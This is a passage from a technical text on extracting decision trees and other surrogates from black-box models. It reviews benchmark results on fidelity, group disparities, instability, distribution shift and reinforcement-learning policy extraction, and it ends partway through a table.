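Some of the improvement probably came from TREPAN's m-of-n questions. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which learns trees with such questions directly from the data, and its heart-disease trees were 74.6% accurate. The remaining 7 or so of the 11 percentage points would be explained by copying the network.

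The extracted tree has less to gain in accuracy when the data are plentiful or the network's lead is small. On heart disease, TREPAN's tree closed 80% of the accuracy gap between C4.5 and the network, but on the protein data, with 20,000 examples, it closed 29%. The protein trees differed more in size. C4.5's averaged 155 questions, while TREPAN's averaged 10, with 36 conditions in total. TREPAN's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant on every data set except promoters.

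In a toy example from *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019), a boosted model, which adds up many small trees, had an F1 score of 0.84. A CART tree at most five questions deep scored 0.63 when trained on the data alone and 0.77 when trained with the boosted model as an oracle.

*One Tree to Explain Them All* (2011) provides broader evidence, using random forests as oracles on 30 public data sets. The single trees were significantly more accurate than trees learned from the training data only, and as accurate as the forests on the test cases. Most were compact, and they reached this accuracy without matching the forests perfectly. But the paper used oracle coaching in its original, narrower sense, in which the analyst already has the inputs of the cases awaiting a decision and fits the tree to the forest's predictions on those cases. This suits a bank deciding a fixed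 batch of applications, though the results are weak evidence of how closely the same tree would match the forest on next month's applications.

### Small margins over ordinary trees

Bastani and colleagues compared their extraction method, which generates new probes inside each branch, with CART on 12 problems. Their method beat CART on the two problems where the black box was a control policy. The table shows the other ten. For classification problems, which have categorical answers, fidelity is measured by F1 score against the black box's answers. For problems with numerical outcomes, it is measured by the mean squared difference from those answers, so lower is better.

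| Data set | Black box | Measure | Bastani and colleagues | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
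| Car fuel economy | Forest | Squared difference | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Car fuel economy | Neural network | Squared difference | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Forest | Squared difference | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | Neural network | Squared difference | 4.27 | 5.10 |

Their method won every comparison, which is unlikely to be luck. But in four of the six classification rows the margin is under 0.025, and for the dermatology forest it is 0.003. Few users would notice the difference. The largest margin, 0.082, is on the prostate cancer data, which cover only 97 patients. That fits the explanation that made-up probes help most when real cases are scarce. But this measurement is also the least precise, because each patient in a test set of 30 changes the score by about three percentage points.

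On the student grades, how closely a tree matched the black box depended on which black box it approximated. The forest's tree typically differed from the forest by about 0.6 of a grade point (the square root of 0.40). The neural network's tree typically differed from the network by about 2.1 points, almost as much as the network's own typical error of 2.6 points. A reader of that second tree would learn rather little about why the network predicted one grade and not another. The other data sets don't show a consistent gap between forests and networks, so an analyst has to measure fidelity separately for each model.

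### Twelve methods on 67 data sets

In the widest comparison, Mairhöfer and colleagues tested 12 ways of approximating a random forest, using 11 simulations and 67 public data sets. They repeated each simulation 100 times and knew the true rule behind the simulated data. Of the public data sets, 28 had numerical outcomes (regression) and 39 had categories (classification). All 12 methods could handle numerical outcomes.

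| Method | What the reader gets | Looks inside the forest | Tested on classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One weighted sum | No | No |
| CART, fitted to the forest's answers | Tree | No | Yes |
| CTree | Tree | No | Yes |
| MOB | Tree | No | No |
| GUIDE | Tree with a linear model in each leaf | No | No |
| SLIM | Tree with a linear model in each leaf | No | No |
| SIRUS | Weighted rules | No | No |
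| Node harvest | Weighted, overlapping rules | No | No |
| RuleFit | Weighted rules and linear effects | No | Yes |
| inTrees | Rule list | Yes | Yes |
| Most representative tree (MRT) | One of the forest's own trees | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial representative tree (ART) | A new tree built to resemble the forest's trees | Yes | Yes |

Each forest had 500 trees. To keep the surrogates similar in size, the researchers required every leaf to hold at least 10% of the training cases where the method allowed it, which limited a tree to ten leaves. For inTrees and RuleFit, which have no leaves, they set a roughly equivalent limit on the number of conditions.

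This limit keeps the trees readable, but it also means that no tree in this comparison could have given a leaf to a group as small as the 1% of applicants with a past bankruptcy. The researchers also merged any category that covered less than 20% of cases into "other" before training. So the results describe how well small surrogates capture a forest's broad pattern, but not how well they capture its exceptions.

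For numerical outcomes, SLIM's predictions were the closest to the forest's on 23 of the 28 data sets. The linear model was among the three closest methods on 14 of them, though it beat SLIM on only three. On those 14, a single weighted sum may be enough to explain the forest's predictions.

SLIM leads partly because its leaves contain linear models, while MOB, CTree and CART had to give one constant answer per leaf. The researchers' complexity count includes SLIM's splits but not the numbers in its leaves. With ten inputs, each leaf can hold ten weights and a constant, so a four-leaf SLIM tree can contain 44 uncounted numbers. GUIDE often made no splits and fitted one linear model to every case, which counts as zero complexity.

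For classification, inTrees matched the forest best by average rank, followed by CTree and CART. inTrees did best on the smallest data sets and those with the most inputs, CTree on those with the fewest inputs, and CART on the largest data sets. The researchers don't claim to explain these patterns, which could easily be accidental because each group had only 13 data sets.

Of the methods tested on classification, CART, CTree and RuleFit are the only ones that an analyst who receives only decisions could use. RuleFit matched the forest poorly in the two simulations with ten categories.

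Mairhöfer and colleagues report their main results as ranks. A rank shows which method matched the forest most closely on a data set, but that method might agree with the forest on 99% of cases or on 80%. Their results are therefore more useful for choosing a method than for judging how far to trust the tree it produces.

### A tree that ignored the forest

As a control, Mairhöfer and colleagues also fitted a CART tree directly to the real outcomes. They used the same settings as for the surrogate CART tree, which was fitted to the forest's predictions, so the two trees differ only in their training data.

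In one simulation, the task was to recognize a digit from the seven segments of a display. Each segment had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the data included 17 irrelevant inputs. The tree fitted to the real outcomes matched the forest's predictions better than any of the surrogates did, although it was not trained on those predictions. Across the three classification simulations, the two CART trees ranked best on average at matching the forest.

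A tree can have high fidelity without containing any information from the black box, if both have learned the same thing about the world. Where real outcomes are available, an analyst can check for this by fitting a second tree to them and measuring how closely it matches the black box. Only the surrogate's advantage in fidelity over that second tree is evidence that the extraction has captured something specific to the black box.

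Copying the forest also had mixed effects on accuracy compared with the control. In the digit simulation without irrelevant inputs, the CART tree fitted to the forest's predictions predicted the true digits better than the one fitted to the outcomes. With the irrelevant inputs, the tree fitted to the outcomes did better. In a simulation where five inputs had large effects, the tree fitted to the outcomes predicted better than all 12 other methods. TREPAN's gains on heart disease were much clearer, but TREPAN could query its network about new patients, while Mairhöfer and colleagues' surrogates learned only from the forest's predictions on its own training cases.

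### The same answers from different variables

Mairhöfer and colleagues also measured *structural similarity*, or how far a surrogate uses the same input variables as the black box. They compared each surrogate with each tree in the forest and averaged the share of variables that only one of the two used.

The methods that matched the forest's predictions best often had low structural similarity to it. In the simulations with linear effects, the linear model's predictions were among the closest to the forest's, but its structural similarity was low. MRT, which is a tree taken from the forest itself, had the highest structural similarity on the public data sets, as expected, but its predictions for numerical outcomes were comparatively far from the forest's. SIRUS had the next highest structural similarity for numerical outcomes, and inTrees did for classification.

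When inputs are correlated, a surrogate can match a system's decisions while using the wrong variables. Suppose a different lender approves everyone with an income above 50, and in the analyst's file applicants with higher incomes always pay higher rent. A tree that uses only rent can then match the lender's decision in every case. Its fidelity is 100%, but it could mislead an applicant into thinking that paying higher rent would help them get approved, when the lender considers only income.

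Low structural similarity is not always a fault, because some of the difference comes from the surrogate being small, which is what the analyst wanted. A tree with nine questions can use at most nine variables, while a forest of 500 trees may use a hundred. An outsider can't calculate structural similarity, because that requires a list of the variables the black box uses. The closest substitute is to change one input at a time and see whether the black box's answers change.

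The simulations also showed whether each method picked the right inputs, because the researchers knew which ones affected the outcome and which were noise. In one simulation, eight inputs affected the outcome and 92 were noise. MRT used all 100. Node harvest typically used seven of the eight relevant inputs and no noise. SIRUS used six and RuleFit used five, also without noise.

Mairhöfer and colleagues count the use of noise variables against a method, which makes sense if the goal is to learn about the world. But if the forest itself relies on a noise variable, an accurate description of the forest should include it. An auditor would want to know that a lender's model responds to something irrelevant, and a surrogate that leaves out such variables would hide this.

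Another simulation closely resembled the couples' benefit with 18 irrelevant boxes on the form. ART and inTrees, which both look inside the forest, used only the two relevant inputs. RuleFit's predictions were the closest to the forest's, but its structural similarity was low.

### Failures and missing results

Node harvest ranked well in the simulations, but it produced results for only 13 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes and stopped with numerical errors on the rest. ART and RuleFit each exceeded a 24-hour limit on every run for two data sets. RuleFit also failed completely on two classification problems and on some runs of four more. SLIM failed on some runs for four data sets, including seven of the ten runs on the prostate cancer data. The averages therefore cover different data sets for different methods, and a method that fails on difficult data can look better than it is.

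Six of the 12 methods have no classification results. The available software for five of them, including SLIM, handles only numerical outcomes, except that SIRUS's also handles two-way classification. The researchers left out the sixth, the linear model, because its classification versions return probabilities that need extra decision rules. Anyone who wants to use the winning methods may also have to maintain the code, because the main public archive of R packages has removed inTrees, SIRUS and node harvest over unresolved technical problems.

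No method was best on every objective. ART usually gave the smallest surrogates, with two to five questions in the simulations, but they seldom matched the forest most closely. The researchers could not directly control the size of MRT's trees, which reached 671 questions in one simulation. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend trying several kinds of surrogate on the data at hand and choosing the simplest stable one that does not perform meaningfully worse than the others.

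### What extra leaves buy

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) shows how fidelity changes with size by comparing trees of several sizes extracted from the same black box. It covers four methods, SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, all with linear models in their leaves. The black boxes included boosted models trained on 1,000 simulated cases, and the researchers repeated each test 100 times. They varied tree size by changing how much improvement a method required before it added a question. The table gives average results on new cases.

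| True rule | Method | Leaves | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups | SLIM | 2.0 | 0.832 |
| Four separate groups | SLIM | 4.0 | 0.987 |
| Four separate groups | MOB | 14.6 | 0.977 |
| Four separate groups | CTree | 13.5 | 0.956 |
| Gradual interaction | SLIM | 2.3 | 0.963 |
| Gradual interaction | SLIM | 7.3 | 0.981 |
| Gradual interaction | SLIM | 14.3 | 0.991 |
| Mixture of both | SLIM | 4.5 | 0.901 |
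| Mixture of both | SLIM | 12.8 | 0.972 |
| Mixture of both | SLIM | 14.8 | 0.976 |

In the first rule, one input has a different effect on the outcome in each of four groups, which are defined by two yes-or-no questions. SLIM's four-leaf trees split only on the two inputs that define the groups, so a reader could see the rule directly. MOB and CTree split mostly on the input whose effect varied. They needed more than three times as many leaves and still matched the black box less closely. An R² of 0.977, though high, doesn't show that a better tree with a third of the leaves exists.

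In the second rule, the effect of one input changes gradually with the value of another, so there are no groups to find. A tree can only approximate this in steps, as it does with the lender's diagonal boundary. Going from 2.3 leaves to 7.3 halves the share of variation that SLIM misses, from 3.7% to 1.9%, and going to 14.3 halves it again. The second halving adds more leaves to read than the first. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that for data like these an analyst should at least consider a different kind of surrogate, such as a sum of curves with a few paired effects.

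An analyst can also put more complexity in the leaves. On a rule with curved effects, SLIM needed about 20 leaves when each leaf held a straight-line model, and around 61% of its questions served only to approximate the curves with straight lines. When each leaf could hold curves, about two leaves were enough for an R² of 0.93. But the reader then has to study a set of graphs in each leaf, so the leaf count understates this version's complexity.

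These simulations favoured the surrogates because the rules involved only a few inputs and the researchers specified the interacting inputs for the boosted models. Loibl (2023), in *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*, also applied the four methods to life-insurance data. The methods performed more similarly as the trees grew deeper, so the choice of method matters most for small trees, which are the ones people can read.

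### Covering fewer cases

A surrogate can also gain fidelity by covering fewer cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy black box that a seven-leaf tree matches on 92% of cases. A tree that covers only part of the input space can match the black box at least as well with seven leaves, or reach the same 92% with fewer. They found a similar pattern with linear surrogates on a diabetes data set. As they shrank the region around one patient, the surrogates generally agreed more with the black box and began to need fewer inputs.

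For the lender that compares income with debt, the gain follows a simple formula. If the two-leaf tree answers only for the share c of applicants with the most extreme incomes, its fidelity on them is

$$1 - \frac{c}{4}$$

A two-leaf tree has 75% fidelity when it covers all applicants, 87.5% when it covers half of them, and 95% when it covers a fifth. A four-leaf tree that covers all applicants also reaches 87.5%, so halving the coverage improves fidelity as much as doubling the leaves. The two-leaf tree is easier to read, but at half coverage it leaves out applicants with middling incomes, for whom the system's decisions are hardest to predict.

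A fidelity figure therefore needs both the number of leaves and the coverage beside it.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The public data sets are mostly small tables. In Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison, no classification problem had more than 5,000 cases. Researchers also reuse them. The comparison's 67 data sets include the heart-disease and voting data on which Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN three decades earlier. Mairhöfer and colleagues took their data sets from the papers that introduced the methods, and inventors have some incentive to show their methods at their best.

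The black boxes are small too. TREPAN's networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested the effect of depth by adding layers to networks trained on five benchmark data sets and fitting local surrogates to each network. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once a network had two or three layers. Trees with soft questions, which send a case partly down both branches, held up better but are harder to read. The paper was written to promote soft trees, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. But a global tree has to approximate the whole network rather than its behavior near one case, so depth probably causes problems for global trees as well.

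In Liu and Yang's test, a language model wrote formulas to approximate clinical prediction models, and neural networks were also the hardest to approximate. The formulas' average error, measured in log-odds, was 0.269 on neural networks and 0.141 on boosted trees. Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be the hardest.

Most of these comparisons also test a surrogate on cases from the same source as the training data. Liu and Yang used later patients, but the usual method is to split one file at random, so the test cases have the same mix of people and the same correlations between inputs. In the rent example, the tree that splits on rent would score 100% on such a test. Suppose the lender then starts to receive applications from people who live with their parents and pay no rent, until they make up 30% of applicants, and half of them have incomes above 50. The tree declines them all,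 so its fidelity drops from 100% to 85%, although the lender hasn't changed its rule.

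## What a high fidelity score can hide

A surrogate with 95% fidelity can still mispredict the system's decision for every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population, because the score doesn't show where the errors fall.

### Errors concentrated in one group

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how unevenly these errors fall across groups in real data in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They used records of personal income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained two black boxes on half of each data set: a neural network and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. They then fitted two global surrogates to each black box's outputs on other cases: a small decision tree and an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. None of the models used sex or race,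 which defined the groups, as an input.

The table shows how far each surrogate's fidelity to the neural network fell below its own average for the worst-served group, in percentage points.

| Data set | Groups | Decision tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex (2) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Bar exam | Race (5) | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Intensive care | Sex (2) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Reoffending | Race (2) | 0.9 | 0.2 |

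With the logistic regression as the black box, the gaps ranged from zero to 3.7 points.

Only the bar exam data show a large gap. They are also the only data with more than two groups, which may exaggerate the gap. Each test set held a tenth of the data, about 2,000 law students, so the smallest racial groups may have had few members. Even if true fidelity were equal across five small groups, chance would push the lowest measured score below the average. A gap of more than ten points is still too large to ignore. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority, so an auditor has to check every group.

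Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result that matters for audits of discrimination. Take two groups, A and B, and let D be the difference between their approval rates. Let r be the surrogate's average signed error in a group, which counts +1 for each wrong approval and −1 for each wrong refusal. Then, for a surrogate g and a black box f,

$$D(g) - D(f) = r_A - r_B$$

Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the tree approves 55% of men and 50% of women. The tree's signed errors are −5 points for men and +10 points for women, so it understates the lender's 20-point gap as 5 points.

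Wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel out in this formula. A tree that wrongly approves 10% of women and wrongly refuses another 10% shows the correct approval rate for women, although its fidelity for them is only 80%. An auditor therefore needs both the fidelity and the signed error for each group. For the tree fitted to the bar exam network, the signed errors of two racial groups differed by an average of 4.9 points. An auditor who relied on that tree would misjudge the racial gaps in the network's predictions by about that much.

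### Why rebalancing often fails

To reduce the gaps, Balagopalan and colleagues copied cases from the smaller groups until every group had equal weight, then refitted the trees. This made no significant difference on most of the data sets, but it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression that predicted deaths in intensive care.

A small tree may have too few splits to represent a second group's rule. Suppose a lender approves employed applicants with incomes above 50 and self-employed applicants with incomes above 70. Incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 5% of applicants are self-employed. A tree that approves everyone with an income above 50 has a fidelity of 100% for the employed, 80% for the self-employed and 99% overall.

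If the analyst gives both groups equal weight, every threshold from 50 to 70 scores the same. A threshold of 60 closes the gap, with 90% fidelity for each group, but fidelity on the real mix of applicants falls from 99% to 90%. The threshold also no longer matches the lender's rule for either group. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of result a "phantom population", an average that represents none of the groups it combines. Splitting on employment first would give 100% fidelity for both groups but add two leaves to the tree.

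Copying cases also adds no information about the smaller group. An analyst who can query the black box could instead submit new probes from that group, but Balagopalan and colleagues didn't try this.

Retraining the black-box neural networks to treat groups more alike worked better. The tree's average gap in fidelity between racial groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 on the bar exam data, and the gap between the sexes fell from 2 points to about 1 on the intensive care data. A developer could use this remedy, but an outside auditor can't retrain the system. Even if an auditor could, the tree would no longer describe the system that made the decisions.

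Further evidence suggests that small samples aren't the main cause. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups and studied LIME's local surrogates. The gap in explanation quality grew when the training data lacked part of the disadvantaged group's range, when the same input had a different effect in each group, and when the black box lacked a relevant input. They also varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, but they don't list this among the factors that increased the gap. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. Global trees may behave differently, but the self-employed example also involves an input whose effect differs between groups.

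### Trees that change when the analyst probes again

An analyst who repeats an extraction with new probes may get a different tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from the same diabetes forest, and about a third of the questions differed between trees even with 20,000 probes per question. Differences spread down the tree because an early question determines which cases the later ones have to separate.

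Chance can affect which questions appear in an extracted tree. Whether this matters depends on how people use the tree, as Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) point out in *Approximation Trees*. If a clinic replaces its model with the tree, the tree's path still correctly explains each decision. But if the clinic keeps the model and uses the tree to understand it, a question that appears in one extraction and not the next is weak evidence about the model.

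Their method keeps adding probes until chance is unlikely to change the choice of question. At each node, it compares the best question with every rival and estimates the probability that a new set of probes would favour the rival. It adds up these probabilities and generates more probes until the total falls below a chosen limit. For one rival, the number of probes has to satisfy

$$n > \frac{2 z^2 \sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

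Here Δ is the difference between the two questions' gains, σ measures how much a single probe can move that difference, and z depends on the risk the analyst accepts (1.28 for a 10% risk). If σ is 0.5, the analyst needs about 8,200 probes when the gains differ by 0.01 and about 820,000 when they differ by 0.001.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data whose true rule was almost a tree. They trained a forest on 1,000 cases and extracted five-layer trees from it 100 times, with a limit of 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million probes per question. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases at all three limits, so the fidelity score did not reveal how much their structure varied. The extractions produced several different structures at the two lower limits, but all produced the same one at 1 million.

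They also applied the method to a forest that diagnosed severe depression from 88 survey questions, with data from 836 people. The program used up to 500,000 probes to choose each question in the tree, and often reached that limit without separating the closest candidates. The most common tree structure still appeared in 86 of 100 extractions. That tree asks each patient at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. The intended use was a shorter screening test, so a clinic could pick one tree and validate it. The other 14 extractions, which produced different structures, are a bigger concern for someone who wants to know which symptoms the forest relies on.

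In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) extend the idea to rule lists and formulas. Their method generates many candidate models, groups those with the same structure, and tests whether new probes would lead to a different group being chosen. Two trees count as the same if they split on the same inputs in the same positions, even with different thresholds. Bastani and colleagues' count also requires the thresholds to match. Zhou, Xu and Hooker also limit the candidates' size, because larger models can have more structures and are harder to stabilise.

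These methods can't settle an exact tie, such as the one between income and debt for the lender that compares them. They also address only the randomness of the probes, so even a perfectly stable extraction might produce a different tree if the developers retrained the black box on a new sample of people. That is a problem for a researcher who wants to learn about depression, but not for an auditor investigating one deployed system.

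### Equally faithful trees that disagree

More probes can make a program choose the same tree every time, but other trees may describe the black box equally well. One tree may indicate that the system uses a protected trait, such as sex or race, while another indicates that it does not. Whether the system used such a trait was part of the controversy over COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending.

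Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women. Nine in ten of the women work part-time, as does one in ten of the men. The lender refuses women who work part-time and approves everyone else. Two trees with one question each describe this lender equally well:

- "Is the applicant a woman?" This tree wrongly refuses women who work full-time, who make up 5% of applicants.
- "Does the applicant work part-time?" This tree wrongly refuses men who work part-time, who also make up 5%.

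Both trees have a fidelity of 95%. An auditor who saw only the first would conclude that the lender discriminates against all women, while one who saw only the second would find no sign that sex matters. A three-leaf tree with both questions has a fidelity of 100%, but with dozens of correlated inputs, a readable tree may not have room for every relevant question.

Models can perform equally well but describe the data differently, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*. *Position* (2024), a paper on the aims of explanation research, credits the name to Breiman. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting explanations of the same system. Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison fits this warning, since the surrogates closest to a forest's predictions often used different variables from the forest.

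The fidelity score can't determine which of these surrogates to choose. *Position* suggests that people with several equally good models can choose on other grounds, including less potential for discrimination. This is sensible for a lender choosing a model to use, because the choice changes its decisions, but choosing a surrogate this way only makes the existing system look fairer. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) call this kind of misrepresentation *fairwashing*, and show that a surrogate can have high fidelity to an unfair black box while appearing considerably less unfair.

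An analyst can report how much the surrogates disagree. *Position* describes *model class reliance*, the range of importance that an input has across all the models that perform well. The same idea applies to surrogates. Shuffling sex among the applicants changes half of the first tree's answers, none of the second tree's, and 25% of the lender's. A range from 0% to 50% is imprecise, but it is less misleading than either figure alone, and it shows that the analyst should query the lender directly. Changing "woman" to "man" on a part-time worker's application turns the refusal into an approval, which proves that the lender uses sex.

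### Surrogates that fail on new populations

The part-time tree would lose fidelity if more men started to work part-time, even if the lender kept its rule. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, measured how much fidelity surrogates lose when they are applied to a different population. They used records of 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. For each dataset, they built surrogates of a neural network with data from one place and tested them on data from the other.

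The table compares MUSE, an earlier method, with the researchers' method, ROPE. Both produce decision sets. Each cell gives fidelity in the original place, then in the new one.

| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one decision set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, several decision sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

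MUSE lost 15 to 18 points. A loss that large would make an already mediocre surrogate close to useless, because on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the black box's more common answer has a fidelity of at least 50%.

ROPE tries to prevent this by making the surrogate match the black box on altered cases as well as real ones. In simplified form, it looks for the surrogate g that minimises

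$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\bigl(g(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

L is the penalty for a disagreement, δ is a change to the inputs, and Δ is the set of allowed changes, which are small and affect few inputs at a time. The method scores the surrogate on the change that causes the worst disagreement. For decision sets, it approximates this worst case by trying a random sample of changes.

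ROPE discourages a surrogate from replacing the black box's real input with a correlated one. A tree that uses rent can match a lender that uses only income, as long as rent and income rise together. But if ROPE changes an applicant's rent and leaves the income alone, the tree's answer can change while the lender's doesn't, and ROPE penalizes the tree for the mismatch.

The results support the method, though less strongly than the small drops suggest. On the bail data, a single ROPE decision set lost only 3 points, but it started 11 points below MUSE and finished just 2 points above it in the new place. It finished further ahead on the school data, by 12 points, and on the health data, by 8. The version with several decision sets did best everywhere, but it gives each group in the population its own set, so the reader has to understand several models.

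Lakkaraju and colleagues also checked whether ROPE recovers the black box's real rules, which higher fidelity alone wouldn't show. They trained a decision set on the bail data as the black box, then extracted surrogates from it using data on defendants from the other state. A single ROPE decision set shared about 6.2 rules with the original, and MUSE's shared about 4.4.

An analyst who still has access to the black box can also check for this problem by submitting this year's applications and comparing the answers with the predictions of last year's tree. If they no longer match, the analyst can fit a new tree.

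### Probes that describe nobody

Altered probes can help a surrogate use the right inputs, but they can also be too unrealistic. Suppose an analyst draws an applicant's age evenly from 20 to 70 and, independently, the number of years in the present job evenly from 0 to 40. About a third of the probes will describe people who started that job before they turned 16. The lender's system will still return answers, but its developers probably never trained or tested it on such people. A tree fitted to these answers may waste leaves on combinations of age and job tenure that no real applicant has.

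Zhou, Zhou and Hooker generate more realistic probes by taking real cases, adding a little random noise to each number and occasionally moving a category to a neighbouring one. Lower in the tree, they use only the real cases that reach the current branch, and check that the altered versions still belong there. Zhou, Xu and Hooker mention more elaborate generators, including neural networks trained to imitate the data, as well as the simple option of drawing each input separately.

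The better kind of probe depends on the purpose. A tree fitted on realistic probes will describe the decisions that real applicants receive, but it may use rent in place of income because the two rise together. In independent probes, income and rent vary separately, so the analyst can see that the lender responds only to income. A reasonable compromise is to fit the tree on realistic probes, then change one input at a time to check whether the black box uses the inputs in the tree.

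### Fidelity to a model that predicts well

A surrogate can also reproduce most of a black box's behaviour while missing what makes the black box accurate. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) demonstrates this with models that predict medical insurance costs. Eshbaugh trained a neural network and a linear model on the real costs, then fitted a second linear model to the network's predictions.

| Model | R² against real costs |
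|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate closely matched the network's predictions, with an R² of 0.92, but it predicted real costs less accurately than the linear model fitted without the network. A surrogate leaves out whatever its simple form can't express. If the developers chose a complex model because simple ones predicted less well, the surrogate may leave out what made the complex model more accurate.

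However, the size of the surrogate's shortfall is hard to believe. The surrogate misses 33% of the variation in costs, while the other linear model misses 22%. If both were the best possible linear fits on the same population, the 11-point difference could come only from errors in the network that vary linearly with the inputs. A linear correction would then remove those errors and raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network is unlikely to have errors this easy to correct, so part of the shortfall probably comes from how the experiment fitted or tested the models.

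Eshbaugh's second experiment used California house prices. He trained the models on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on homes in that range and in the lowest and highest 10%. The linear surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in the middle and top groups, but only 0.29 in the bottom group.

The surrogate had nearly the same fidelity in the middle range and at the top, but it predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle and more accurately at the top. The network's typical error had risen from 0.52 to 0.93 because it was predicting prices for homes unlike those in its training data, and the surrogate's fidelity did not reveal this.

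This matters less to an auditor than to someone who extracts a tree to learn about medical costs or disease. That person should also fit a simple model directly to the real outcomes and check how much of the black box's accuracy advantage over that model the surrogate keeps. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree kept most of its network's advantage, but Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate kept none.

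## Control policies, images and language models

An analyst can fit surrogates to control policies, image classifiers and language models, but has to collect the probes differently than for a lending system, ask different kinds of question, or both. A lender's decision about one applicant has no effect on the next applicant, and every input on the application form has a name. When a controller steers a machine, however, each action changes the situation it faces next. An image classifier works from pixels, which mean little to a reader one at a time. A language model takes free text and may answer the same question differently on a second try.

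### When one mistake leads to the next

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state of a system. Reinforcement learning produces policies by trial and error, adjusting them to collect as much reward as possible. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A policy that keeps the pole up for the whole test scores 200.

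A simple method is to record the states visited by a neural network that balances a pole, along with its action in each, and fit a tree to them. Suppose the tree has 99% fidelity on such states. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong push in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. After a wrong push, the pole may lean further than it ever did under the network. The tree has no data from such states, so it is more likely to make a second mistake. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these errors accumulate because the cases are no longer independent draws from one distribution. The tree's actions determine which states it reaches, so its fidelity on the network's states can be a poor guide to its fidelity on the states it reaches itself.

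An algorithm called DAgger, from 2011, deals with this by letting the copy drive and asking the original what it would have done. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted it to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. Run the latest tree (or the network, in the first round) and record the states it visits.
2. Query the network for its action in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
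3. Draw a sample from all the data, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART.

At the end, VIPER keeps whichever tree performed best. The sampling weight of a state s is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the future reward if the network stays in control from state s. Q(s,a) is the future reward if the controller takes action a first and the network takes over afterwards. When the pole is nearly upright, the network can recover from either push, so the weight might be 150 − 149 = 1. When the pole is about to fall, the wrong push leaves no future reward, so the weight might be 150 − 0 = 150. VIPER would then sample the second state 150 times as often as the first.

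Calculating these weights requires more than the network's actions. VIPER uses Q from networks that calculate it, and the logarithm of each action's probability from networks that output probabilities. Someone who sees only the actions can still use DAgger.

An example from the paper shows how poorly fidelity can predict reward. A long corridor has a large prize through a side exit near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The black box starts in the middle, walks left and takes the exit. If the corridor runs 100 steps each way, a copy that always walks left agrees with the black box about 99% of the time, but it walks past the exit and wins nothing. A copy that always walks right agrees about 1% of the time and wins almost as much as the black box.

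The copy that walks right scores better on VIPER's measure. That ranking suits an engineer who wants to replace the black box with a tree, but the copy would mislead an auditor about nearly every step. In practice, a tree that earns the full reward usually has to act much like the network in the states that matter, though the reward alone doesn't prove that it does.

### Proofs about the tree, not the network

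Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama wanted trees because software can prove properties of a tree that are hard to prove for a neural network. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini still describe the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies as a major barrier to using them. The table shows VIPER's main results. Toy Pong is a simplified game in which a wall replaces the opponent, and half-cheetah is a simulated running robot.

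| Task | Leaves | Tree's reward | Network's reward | What the researchers proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
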